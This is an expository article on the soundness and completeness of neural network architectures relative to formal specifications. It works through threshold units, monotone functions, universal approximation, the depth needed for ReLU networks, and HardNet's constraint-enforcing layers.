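# Soundness and completeness of neural network families relative to a formal specification

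## What soundness and completeness mean for a family of networks

Soundness and completeness describe how a neural network design relates to a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the network must do. A design is sound if no setting of its parameters makes it violate the specification. It is complete if, for every behaviour the specification allows, some setting produces it. The terms come from logic, where a sound proof system proves only true statements and a complete one proves all of them. Soundness guarantees before training that the network will meet the specification, and completeness means that this guarantee doesn't exclude any acceptable behaviour.

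A neural network is a function made of simple arithmetic steps. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which doubles a number x, adds 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Replacing the 2 and the 1 with letters gives max(0, wx + b), which defines a function for each choice of w and b. A formula like this, with its numbers left open, is called an *architecture*, or network family. The numbers w and b are its *parameters*, written together as θ. Training adjusts θ automatically until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks in practical use repeat this pattern with many inputs and often billions of parameters.

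The *realisable set*, A, is the set of all functions that the architecture computes as θ ranges over its allowed values. For max(0, wx + b), A contains the nonnegative constant functions and the "hinges", which are zero on one side of a point and rise linearly on the other. It does not contain x² or any function that takes negative values. Different settings can give the same function (w = 0 gives zero everywhere, whether b is −1 or −2), and A contains that function only once. The allowed values are part of the architecture, so requiring w ≥ 0 removes the downward-sloping hinges from A.

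A *specification* is a precise statement of what a function must satisfy on a stated domain of inputs, and the *permitted set*, H, is the set of all functions that satisfy it. For example, "the output is never negative, for any real x" is a specification. H usually contains many functions, because a specification for a network seldom defines the whole task. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in an image, which is why people use a network for it. But people can write down some property that every acceptable network must have.

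The family of networks of the form max(0, wx + b) is sound for the specification "the output is never negative", because the last step replaces any negative value with 0, whatever w and b are. The family is not complete, because x² is also never negative and no choice of w and b produces it.

### The two inclusions

Hevapathige and Seneviratne (2026), in *From Specification to Architecture*, state the two properties as inclusions between sets. Their paper, from March 2026, proposes a "Theory Compiler", a program that would turn a scientific theory into an architecture, so the theory plays the part of the specification. In symbols:

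- soundness: A ⊆ H
- completeness: H ⊆ A

When both hold, A = H, and the architecture computes the permitted functions and no others.

A family of networks is sound if, for every parameter setting θ, the resulting function satisfies the specification. A single θ that violates the specification refutes soundness. The family is complete if, for every function the specification permits, some θ computes it. Refuting completeness requires finding a permitted function and proving that no θ computes it. There are usually infinitely many settings, so trying them one at a time can't complete the proof. Neither property depends on data, so a sound architecture satisfies its specification before and after training, even if the training examples are bad.

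Hevapathige and Seneviratne also define the terms in prose, but their prose definition of soundness is looser than the formula. A model is sound in this sense if "every output satisfies all constraints" for all inputs. This agrees with the formula for a requirement such as "never negative", which concerns one output at a time, but the two definitions differ for many other requirements. One example is an examination rule under which passing one more subject must never turn a success into a failure. Success for a student with two passes is acceptable on its own, and so is failure for a student with three. Only the two together can break the rule, so checking outputs one at a time would not reveal the violation. The prose definition also refers only to constraints among the theory's relations, which govern how its parts combine, although the paper lists the symmetries and conservation laws themselves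 as a separate component. The formula is the better definition because it avoids both problems by making membership of H depend on the whole function and the whole theory.

Either property is easy to get alone. A network that ignores its input and always outputs 0 has exactly one function in A. If the specification permits that function, the network is sound but useless. An architecture that can compute every function on the domain is complete for any specification, but unsound for any specification that forbids at least one function. Such architectures exist when the number of possible inputs is finite. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) note in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* that, for n inputs that are each 0 or 1, one intermediate layer of 2ⁿ simple units is enough to compute every function with output 0 or 1.

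For continuous functions of real numbers, the nearest equivalent is *approximate completeness*. By the universal approximation theorem, networks built from steps like max(0, z) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. The intermediate layer may have to grow without limit as the required accuracy increases, so the theorem does not make any one architecture of fixed size complete.

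A buyer or reviewer doesn't learn much from a claim of soundness without a claim about completeness. They also need to know what the architecture can still compute.

### Two other meanings of the same words

Neighbouring fields use both words for something else, and papers on neural networks draw on all of these fields.

A *verifier* is a program that decides whether one network with fixed weights satisfies a property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds. It calls a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that is not there. Both terms describe the verifier and give no information about the family that the network came from. For example, a sound and complete verifier may correctly report that some network violates the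 specification, which proves that the network's architecture is unsound.

Software engineers also do the reverse and assess a specification against an existing program. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat both the program and the specification as sets of input-output pairs. They call a specification sound if it admits every pair that the program can produce, and complete if it admits no others. In one of their examples, a routine returns the largest element of an array. The specification "the result is at least as large as every element" is sound but incomplete, because it also admits 100 as the answer for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

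In both settings, soundness means that the specification contains the implementation, but the object being judged differs. A sound architecture must be small enough to fit inside the specification, while a sound specification must be large enough to contain the implementation. An architecture is therefore trivially sound if it computes only one function and that function is permitted, whereas a specification is trivially sound if it permits everything. Huang and colleagues mention that an automatic checker will pass such a specification for any program.

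### A case small enough to list

A can be described exactly in only a few cases. For example, if every step of a layered network is linear, A is the set of all linear maps whose rank is at most the width of the narrowest layer. Baldi and Vershynin wrote in 2019 that beyond this and a handful of other cases, "very little is known". One of those other cases is a single *threshold unit*, and when the unit has two inputs, A is small enough to write out in full.

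A threshold unit takes inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t, and 0 if not.

The weights and t are the parameters. (Many texts write a bias b in place of −t.) Two inputs can take four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions from them to 0 or 1. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, lists the 14 that a unit can compute. The two missing are exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its complement. To compute XOR, a unit would need w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. It would also need 0 < t and w₁ + w₂ < t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ < 2t. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of parameters computes XOR.

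For the specification, take monotonicity: changing an input from 0 to 1 must never change the output from 1 to 0. This is the examination rule from above, with each input recording whether the student passed one subject. Six of the 16 functions satisfy it. Each of them has a threshold unit with no negative weight:

| Monotone function | w₁ | w₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
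| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table proves completeness for the architecture "one threshold unit, two inputs, weights at least zero". Soundness must be proved for all settings. Changing an input from 0 to 1 adds that input's weight to the total. Since the weight is not negative, the total does not fall, so a total that had reached t still reaches it. The architecture is therefore both sound and complete, which means A = H.

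Without the restriction on the weights, the unit computes the same six functions and eight others, including NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. This architecture is complete for monotonicity but not sound. Soundness and completeness depend on the specification as well as the architecture. For example, the unrestricted unit is neither sound nor complete for the specification "(0,1) and (1,0) must give the same output", which permits eight functions, including XOR and its complement.

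The soundness argument works for any number of inputs, but completeness fails as the number of inputs grows. In her doctoral thesis on decision aiding, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, Ersek Uyanık (2023) studied rules that accept a candidate who meets a sufficient set of criteria, where meeting more criteria never leads to rejection. These rules are the monotone functions. For up to six criteria, she generated every such rule, leaving out copies that differ only in the labels of the criteria, and used a linear program to test whether weights and a threshold could reproduce each one.

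| Inputs | Monotone functions (H) | Within reach of one unit with non-negative weights (A) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 168 | 150 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 7,581 | 3,287 | 43.4% |
| 6 | 7,828,354 | 244,158 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 2,414,682,040,998 | 66,291,591 | 0.003% |

The count of 66,291,591 comes from *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). This sequence matches the thesis in every earlier row. It counts threshold functions with weights of either sign, but treats two functions as the same if negating some inputs turns one into the other. Its total equals the number of functions that non-negative weights can reach, because negating an input flips the sign of its weight, so each group contains exactly one such function.

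The first failures come at four inputs, and one of them is (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄). Let the inputs stand for French, English, Maths and Physics, the subjects in an example of Ersek Uyanık's. A student succeeds by passing both languages or both sciences. Four particular students then impose four conditions on the weights:

- passes in French and English only, succeeds: w₁ + w₂ ≥ t
- passes in Maths and Physics only, succeeds: w₃ + w₄ ≥ t
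- passes in French and Maths only, fails: w₁ + w₃ < t
- passes in English and Physics only, fails: w₂ + w₄ < t

Adding the two success inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≥ 2t, and adding the two failure inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ < 2t. These contradict each other, so no setting computes this function. The argument doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so allowing negative weights would not help.

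Ersek Uyanık works through a companion rule, "at least one language and at least one science", and reaches a contradiction the same way. If we ignore how the inputs are labelled, the 18 missing functions fall into three patterns, with 3, 12 and 3 members. In each pattern, some pair of successes and some pair of failures use the same four inputs, so the same sum rules the function out. By a classical theorem, quoted in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017), a single threshold unit cannot compute a function if and only if some list of inputs with output 1 has the same sum as an equally long list of inputs with output 0, repeats allowed. Every failure of completeness for this architecture therefore has a finite certificate that can be checked by addition. *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* (2016) cites a polynomial-time method for deciding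 whether such a certificate exists for any monotone function given as a full list of its minimal sufficient combinations.

Adding a *hidden layer*, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, closes the gap. One hidden unit can compute x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and another x₃ + x₄ ≥ 2, with the output unit returning 1 if at least one of them does. Every weight is 0 or 1, so each unit is monotone. A composition of monotone functions is also monotone, so adding the layer preserves soundness.

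This construction works for every monotone function, because each one is an "or" over its minimal sufficient combinations. It is enough to give each combination its own hidden unit, with weight 1 on its members and a threshold equal to their number. *Counting inequivalent monotone Boolean functions* (2012) uses a theorem of Sperner to show that a monotone function of n inputs has at most "n choose n/2" minimal combinations, rounding n/2 down. An architecture with that many hidden units and non-negative weights is therefore sound and complete for monotone functions of n inputs. This comes to 6 hidden units for four inputs, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty. Particular functions often need far fewer, and the examination rule needed only two, but representing all of H this way requires enough hidden units for the function that needs the most.

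### What examples leave open

So far no training has taken place. Suppose an unrestricted two-input unit now trains on two examples: (0,1) should give 1, and (1,0) should give 1. The examples leave (0,0) and (1,1) open, so four of the 16 functions agree with them. One of the four is XOR, which the unit cannot compute. Three possible outcomes remain:

- OR, for instance with weights 1 and 1 and t = 1
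- constant 1, with weights 0 and 0 and t = 0
- NAND, with weights −1 and −1 and t = −1

All three fit both examples. NAND is not monotone, since changing the input from (0,1) to (1,1) lowers its output from 1 to 0. Which of the three training produces depends on the starting weights and the procedure. For example, a procedure that changes weights only after a mistake will keep the NAND weights if it starts with them, because they produce no mistakes on these two examples.

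With non-negative weights, training can only produce a monotone function, so it cannot produce NAND. The examples still do not determine whether the learned function is OR or constant 1. Soundness guarantees that this function is in the permitted set, but not that it is the one the designer intended.

Anthony's paper studies the "specification number" of a threshold function, which is the smallest number of labelled examples that single it out among all threshold functions. "Specification" here means the set of labelled examples, not a formal specification. A threshold function of n inputs has a specification number of at least n + 1, so a function of two inputs needs at least three examples. OR needs exactly three: (0,1)→1, (1,0)→1 and (0,0)→0. NAND also needs three, with (1,1)→0 in place of (0,0)→0. The constant function 1 needs all four.

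Anthony shows that the number of examples needed, averaged over all threshold functions of n inputs, is at most 2n. This assumes that somebody who already knows the function chooses the most informative examples, and the worst case is far above the average. For every input combination, some threshold function outputs 0 on that combination and 1 on all others. Establishing from examples alone that an unrestricted unit always outputs 1 therefore requires checking all 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for thirty inputs. A unit with non-negative weights needs only one example. If it outputs 1 when every input is 0, it must also output 1 for every other input, because it is monotonic.

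### How fast the list grows

Every function could be listed above because there were only 16. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions from n binary inputs to 0 or 1, which is 65,536 for four inputs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six. Monotone functions are much rarer, but there are still about 2.9 × 10⁴¹ of them for nine inputs, a number mathematicians first computed in 2023. Ersek Uyanık's program needed about a second for each of the 16,353 essentially different rules on six criteria, or more than four hours in all. At the same speed, it would need over fifteen years for the 490,013,148 such rules on seven criteria.

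The realisable set also grows quickly. Baldi and Vershynin measure it by its *capacity*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in A. A single threshold unit with n inputs has a capacity between n(n−1)/2 and n², so a unit with thirty inputs can compute at least 2⁴³⁵ different functions. For layered networks of these units, they prove that the capacity is, up to a constant factor, a sum of products of three layer sizes. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, which is small by current standards, this sum is 1,010,000. The network's capacity is at most this sum and at least a constant fraction of it.

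These counts are all for inputs of 0 and 1. When the inputs are real numbers, A is generally infinite, as it was for max(0, wx + b), so its members cannot be checked one by one. A proof of soundness then has to cover every θ at once, as the argument about non-negative weights did, and a refutation of completeness has to rule out every θ at once, as the example of the four students did.

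## Stating the specification and the standard of match

To prove that a family of networks is sound or complete for real-number inputs, the designer must first specify the domain of inputs, the kind of requirement, the background class of functions that H belongs to, and whether the architecture is fixed at one size or ranges over every size. Changing any of these can turn a true claim into a false one. Where exact equality cannot be achieved, the designer must also choose a measure of distance. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, fixes a set of target functions and such a measure before asking what a network can approximate.

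### Domain, requirement and background class

In the earlier family max(0, wx + b), the settings that keep the output at most 1 depend on which inputs are allowed. If x can be any real number, only the settings with w = 0 and b ≤ 1 work, because any nonzero slope makes the output exceed 1 for some x. If x lies between 0 and 1, any setting with b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1 works. The setting w = 1, b = 0 then passes, although it gives 2 at x = 2. Soundness on a region guarantees nothing outside it, so somebody has to make sure that the network in use receives only inputs from that region.

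A bounded region also makes completeness easier to achieve. For example, ReLU networks, whose hidden units all apply the function max(0, z), called *ReLU*, can approximate x² to any desired accuracy between −100 and 100. They can't do this over the whole real line, because a ReLU network with one input has finitely many bends. Its graph is a straight line beyond the last bend, so its distance from x² grows without limit.

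Requirements differ in how many inputs they tie together:

| The requirement concerns | Example | Formula, for all x and y in the domain | A violation shows up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| each output alone | bounds | 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 | one input |
| pairs of inputs | monotonicity | if x ≤ y in every coordinate, then f(x) ≤ f(y) | two inputs |
| pairs of inputs | symmetry | f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₂, x₁) | two inputs |
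| pairs of inputs | slope limit | \|f(x) − f(y)\| ≤ ‖x − y‖ | two inputs |
| derivatives | motion of a spring | f″(x) = −f(x) | one input, with the derivatives there |

The same requirement can often be stated in more than one of these forms, and the forms are not always equivalent. For example, requiring f′(x) ≥ 0 wherever the derivative exists does not guarantee that f is monotone in x. The sawtooth x − ⌊x⌋ has slope 1 wherever it is differentiable, but it drops from almost 1 to 0 at every whole number. If the background class contains only continuous piecewise linear functions, the sawtooth is excluded, and a slope of at least 0 on every piece does imply monotonicity.

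The background class also matters for completeness. Suppose the specification is "never negative". If the background class is all functions, H includes a step that jumps from 0 to 1, which no ReLU network computes because ReLU networks are continuous. If the class is continuous functions, H excludes the step but still includes x², which no ReLU network computes because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. If the class is continuous piecewise linear functions, H excludes both, and exact completeness becomes possible. A narrow background class makes a completeness claim easier to prove but less informative, so a reviewer should check the paper's details for one.

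### One size or every size

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines one set of functions for networks up to a given depth and width, where width is the number of units in the largest layer, and a second set that combines all widths. Most completeness theorems concern the second set, although engineers train a network from the first.

Exact completeness usually fails in the first set because a ReLU network with a fixed number of units can produce only a limited number of linear pieces. Each unit is either on or off at a given input, and while no unit switches, the network is linear. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) concludes that a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions, because there are at most 2^N on-off patterns. Ten units give at most 1,024 regions, so no setting of them computes a zigzag with 1,025 pieces,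 even though such a zigzag satisfies the bounds in the table if it stays between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to any specification that permits functions with arbitrarily many pieces, including monotonicity and slope limits. Exceptions include the family wx + b, which has two parameters and computes every function of the form "linear plus a constant" of one input, so it is exactly complete for that specification.

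Even with every width allowed, ReLU networks miss all the curved functions. Researchers therefore settle for approximate completeness, which the universal approximation theorem provides. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the classical version for networks with one hidden layer:

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

Here σ is any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. For every continuous function f on the unit cube (each input between 0 and 1) and every ε > 0, some G of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. Cybenko does not limit the number of units N or the size of the weights, and remarks that exact representation "is asking for too much". The proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated this way and derives a contradiction, so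 it does not show how many units a given f needs.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a sharper version of the universal approximation theorem, due to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken. For commonly used activations and many others, networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width can approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely on every closed, bounded region if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of degree-3 polynomials, for example, has degree at most 3, however many units the layer has.

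For x² between 0 and 1 the approximation is easy to write down. Ye starts from a tent function g that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, made of three ReLU units. Applying g to its own output s times in all gives a row of 2^(s−1) narrower tents, g_s. The function

x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m

agrees with x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points and joins them with straight lines. Its largest error is 1/2^(2m+2). Fifteen hidden units (m = 5) bring the error down to 1/4096, and three more divide it by four.

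None of this ensures that the approximating network satisfies a specification. If the specification limits outputs to at most 1, a network within 0.01 of a function that reaches 1 may well reach 1.01. Restricting the weights can prevent such violations, but it may make the family incomplete. For limits on slope, Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, report an architecture that is both sound and complete. However, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove that ReLU networks with non-negative weights cannot even approximate max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square.

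### Largest error and average error

Two measures of the distance between f and g are common. The largest error is the supremum of |f(x) − g(x)| over the domain, which is the maximum when one exists. The average, or L^p, error is (∫ |f(x) − g(x)|^p dx)^(1/p) for some p ≥ 1. When p = 1 and the domain has volume 1, this is the mean of |f(x) − g(x)|.

A small average error can hide a large local one. Let the specification be "at most ½ for every x between 0 and 1", and let the intended function be constantly 0. Three ReLU units produce a spike of height 1 at a point c:

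s(x) = [max(0, x − c + δ) − 2 max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − δ)] / δ

The spike is 0 everywhere except within δ of c. Its average error for p = 1 is δ, so with δ = 0.001 the network is on average within 0.001 of a permitted function. Its largest error is 1, and at c it exceeds the limit by ½. About one in a thousand randomly chosen inputs would reveal the violation. A theorem about average error therefore can't establish that a network meets a requirement on every input.

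Average error is useful when the target jumps. Near a jump from 0 to 1, a continuous network has an error of at least ½ somewhere, so no theorem can guarantee an arbitrarily small largest error for such targets. Cybenko considers classification, where the target assigns each input the number of its class. He proves that for any ε > 0, some network is within ε of this target except on a set of inputs with total volume below ε, but the theorem does not determine where in the cube those inputs lie.

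If there are only two classes, "inside a closed region D" and "outside it", Cybenko can do better by replacing the jump with a ramp that is 1 on D and falls to 0 at distance ε from it. The ramp is continuous, so some network stays within ½ of it everywhere. Reading an output of ½ or more as "inside" then correctly classifies every point of D and every point at least ε away, so errors can occur only in the strip between. A designer can therefore make an impossible requirement achievable by writing the specification to accept either answer in that strip.

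A function can match another closely in value and still have very different derivatives. A fine zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 can stay within 0.001 of the constant 0, yet its slope is wrong by 1 wherever it is defined. If the specification includes requirements on derivatives, the distance has to include them too. Ye defines such a distance as the largest error over the function and all its derivatives up to a chosen order.

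### Limits of permitted functions

A specification is *closed* if every limit of permitted functions is itself permitted, under the chosen measure of distance. The strict requirement f(x) < 1 is not closed, because the constant functions 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on all satisfy it but approach the constant 1, which does not. The requirement f(x) ≤ 1 is closed under largest error, because numbers that are all at most 1 cannot have a limit above 1. Monotonicity, symmetry and slope limits written with ≤ or = are also closed under largest error, for the same reason.

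If H is closed and an architecture is sound and approximately complete, the architecture can approach exactly the functions in H. If H is not closed, the architecture can also approach forbidden functions, and training can move it towards them. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a common last step because its values lie strictly between 0 and 1. At z = 40 its value is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so a program that relies on f(x) < 1 can fail. Requiring f(x) ≤ 0.99 instead makes the specification closed and leaves room for rounding.

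The realisable set may also not be closed. Two ReLU units compute the ramp n·max(0, x) − n·max(0, x − 1/n), which rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/n. As n grows, the area between the ramp and a step shrinks to zero, but no choice of weights makes the two units compute the step exactly. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that, when closeness is measured by average error, the realisable set is not closed for a network of any fixed size and every activation in practical use. When a target has no best approximation, as here, the weights must grow without bound as the error approaches its lowest possible value. Capping the weights makes the set closed, but the network can then no longer get arbitrarily close to the step.

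Petersen and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of fixed width, the set of realisable functions on a closed, bounded region is closed when error is measured by its largest value. So if such a family is not exactly complete for a specification, it is not approximately complete either, and only more units can make it so.

### ReLU networks and piecewise linear functions

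One important case of exact equality is that ReLU networks of all sizes compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. A function is continuous piecewise linear if it is continuous and its domain splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, on each of which it is linear plus a constant. Every ReLU network computes such a function because each step in the network is continuous piecewise linear, and combining such steps gives another function of the same kind. Proving that every continuous piecewise linear function is computed by some ReLU network requires constructing the network.

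For a function of one input, the construction adds a ReLU unit at each bend in the graph, weighted by the change in slope from left to right. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the formula. For example, a function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 2 until x = 1 and then falls with slope −1 is 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1). *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 units and at most p to represent a function with p pieces.

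Arora and colleagues use Wang and Sun's theorem that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of at most n + 1 functions that are linear plus a constant. So it is enough to compute these maxima. Since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b), one hidden layer can replace each pair of numbers with the larger one. Repeating this finds the largest of n + 1 numbers in ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

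One hidden layer is not enough for two or more inputs. Each hidden unit bends the graph along an entire straight line, with the same change of slope all along it. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, and no sum of full-line bends can produce a bend that ends at a point. It was harder to determine whether the number of layers must grow with n. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the logarithmic bound was the best possible, and Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved this for networks with integer weights.

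For unrestricted weights the conjecture turned out to be false. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) gives a formula for the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. It is half of a sum of nine terms, five added and four subtracted, and a typical term is

max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) )

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima, and the second computes the outer one. If x₁ = 1 and the other inputs are 0, the five added terms are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the four subtracted terms are all 1, and half the total is 1, as it should be. Whole-number weights could not produce the factor of one half.

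In June 2026, *Representation Costs in Data Science* described the number of layers needed in general as "largely open". In July, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* reached twelve numbers by a computer search that reduced the problem to a finite system of linear equations. In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of any number of inputs.

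| Result | Hidden layers that suffice for n inputs | For 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ | 10 |
| *Better Neural Network Expressivity* | ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1 | 8 |
| *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* | ⌈log₆((n + 1)/2)⌉ + 1 | 5 |
| Brunck and colleagues | 2 | 2 |

This result is easy to misquote because papers count depth in two ways. Bakaev and colleagues count only hidden layers, so they report it as "depth two". Arora and colleagues also count the output layer, which makes it depth three. Under the second convention, a depth-two network has one hidden layer, and the theorem would be false for it.

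The proof translates functions into shapes. A maximum of linear functions corresponds to the smallest convex shape that contains their coefficient vectors, and the maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron. Brunck and colleagues assemble the simplex from pyramids whose bases are slanted boxes. Each pyramid corresponds to a function of the form max(ℓ, max(a₁, b₁) + max(a₂, b₂) + …), where each letter is a linear function, and two hidden layers compute it. The pyramids do not fit perfectly, but the leftovers have lower dimension and correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so induction on n handles them. The team found two proofs, with substantial contributions from AI models, and Claude Code formalized one in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

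The shallower construction is much wider. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplifies the construction for the maximum of N numbers and gives exact widths. For ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while a knockout tournament takes four hidden layers and 31 units. Zimmermann does not show that two hidden layers need this many units, and finding the weights is intractable for large N.

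For other functions, though, Arora and colleagues prove that a shallow network must be large. They construct functions that 80 units can compute in 40 hidden layers of two units each, but that need more than a million units in two hidden layers. But according to *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025), when a function has only two inputs, two hidden layers and a number of units proportional to its number of pieces are always enough.

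The equality gives us an exact match for the "never negative" example. The architecture is a ReLU network of any size, followed by one more max(0, z) at the output. It is sound for the same reason as max(0, wx + b). It is also exactly complete within the continuous piecewise linear functions, because any such function g that is never negative equals max(0, g), and some ReLU network computes g. Researchers have found another kind of exact match, between networks and logics, for some specifications on sequences of symbols.

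### Two checks on the specification

The most basic test of a specification, worth doing before designing anything around it, is whether any function satisfies it. Suppose a designer asks for f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and a slope of at most 1. These requirements contradict each other, so H, the set of functions that satisfy the specification, is empty. Every architecture is then complete, because H contains no functions for it to miss, but none is sound, because every function it can represent violates the specification. Such a conflict is harder to see in a list of fifty requirements, but finding one function that meets them all rules it out.

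The example has to come from the background class. The spring equation f″(x) = −f(x) with f(0) = 1 has the solution cos x, but no piecewise linear function satisfies it, because f″ is 0 on each piece, so f would have to be 0 there too. Likewise, no continuous function on an interval takes both values 0 and 1 but no value in between.

The other test is whether H contains the function that the designer wants. For example, a network might predict the benefit of a drug from its dose x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, under the specification that a higher dose never lowers the benefit. If the true benefit is 4x(1 − x), it rises to 1 at the middle dose and falls back to 0 at the highest. A monotone f must have f(1) ≥ f(½), so its errors at these two doses add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least ½. A sound architecture can represent only monotone functions, so it would have an error this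 large however much data the designer collected.

Trusted examples can expose a mistake like this early. Two reliable measurements that break the monotonicity rule are enough to reject it, but finding many pairs that obey the rule does not prove that it holds at unmeasured doses.

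## Constraints on each output

Requirements on each output alone are the easiest to guarantee, because the architecture can end with a layer that moves any output into the permitted set. Let C(x) be the set of outputs that the specification permits at input x, and let P be a function that turns any vector into a member of C(x). If f is an unrestricted network, then P(f(x)) meets the specification for every x and every setting of the weights. The final max(0, z) in the "never negative" example is a layer of this kind. Soundness takes one line to prove, so these designs differ mainly in how much computation they need and which permitted functions they cannot represent.

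### Sigmoid, softmax and clipping

The sigmoid keeps an output between 0 and 1, and rescaling it gives any other interval. Its counterpart for probabilities is *softmax*, which turns n numbers z₁, …, zₙ into n positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Softmax turns (5, 0) into about (0.9933, 0.0067). Because e^(zᵢ) is always positive, no entry can be 0, except through rounding. A network ending in softmax is sound and approximately complete, but it is not exactly complete because the permitted set includes boundary points such as (1, 0). If the designer knows a class is impossible, the program can leave it out of the softmax sum, as language models do with forbidden tokens.

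Clipping, min(1, max(0, z)), can output exactly 0 and 1, unlike the sigmoid. It also leaves permitted outputs unchanged, so if the unrestricted network can compute a permitted function, the clipped network can too. During training, however, if z is above 1 for some example, a small change in z doesn't change the clipped output, so the example gives no information about which way to move the weights. The sigmoid has a small but nonzero slope there.

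### HardNet's correction for linear constraints

Clipping treats each output separately. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend it to weighted sums of outputs, with weights and bounds that may depend on the input:

b_l(x) ≤ A(x)f(x) ≤ b_u(x)

Each row of the matrix A(x) holds the weights of one sum, and b_l(x) and b_u(x) hold the lower and upper bounds on those sums. Setting the two bounds equal gives an equality constraint, and making one of them infinite gives a one-sided constraint.

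For a single constraint a·f ≤ b, the correction is

P(f) = f − a · max(0, a·f − b) / ‖a‖²

Suppose the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second. Then a = [−1; x] and b = 0. If the network outputs [3; 5] at x = 1, then a·f = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts [−1; 1] and outputs [4; 4].

For several constraints, the formula is

P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

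and ReLU acts on each entry. To prove soundness, multiply both sides by A. Since AA⁺ is the identity, the result is Af plus the bracket. A sum below its lower bound rises to that bound, a sum above its upper bound falls to that bound, and every other sum stays the same. HardNet therefore clips the sums and uses A⁺ to find outputs that produce them.

The proof assumes that some output satisfies all the constraints at each x, and that A(x) has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. The rank condition limits the number of rows to the number of outputs. It fails even for the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 on one output y, because both rows are [1], so AAᵀ has no inverse. The usual substitute for A⁺ then averages the two corrections. An output of −1 must rise by 1 to satisfy y ≥ 0 and by 2 to satisfy y ≥ 1, so the average raises it by 1.5 to 0.5, which still violates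 y ≥ 1.

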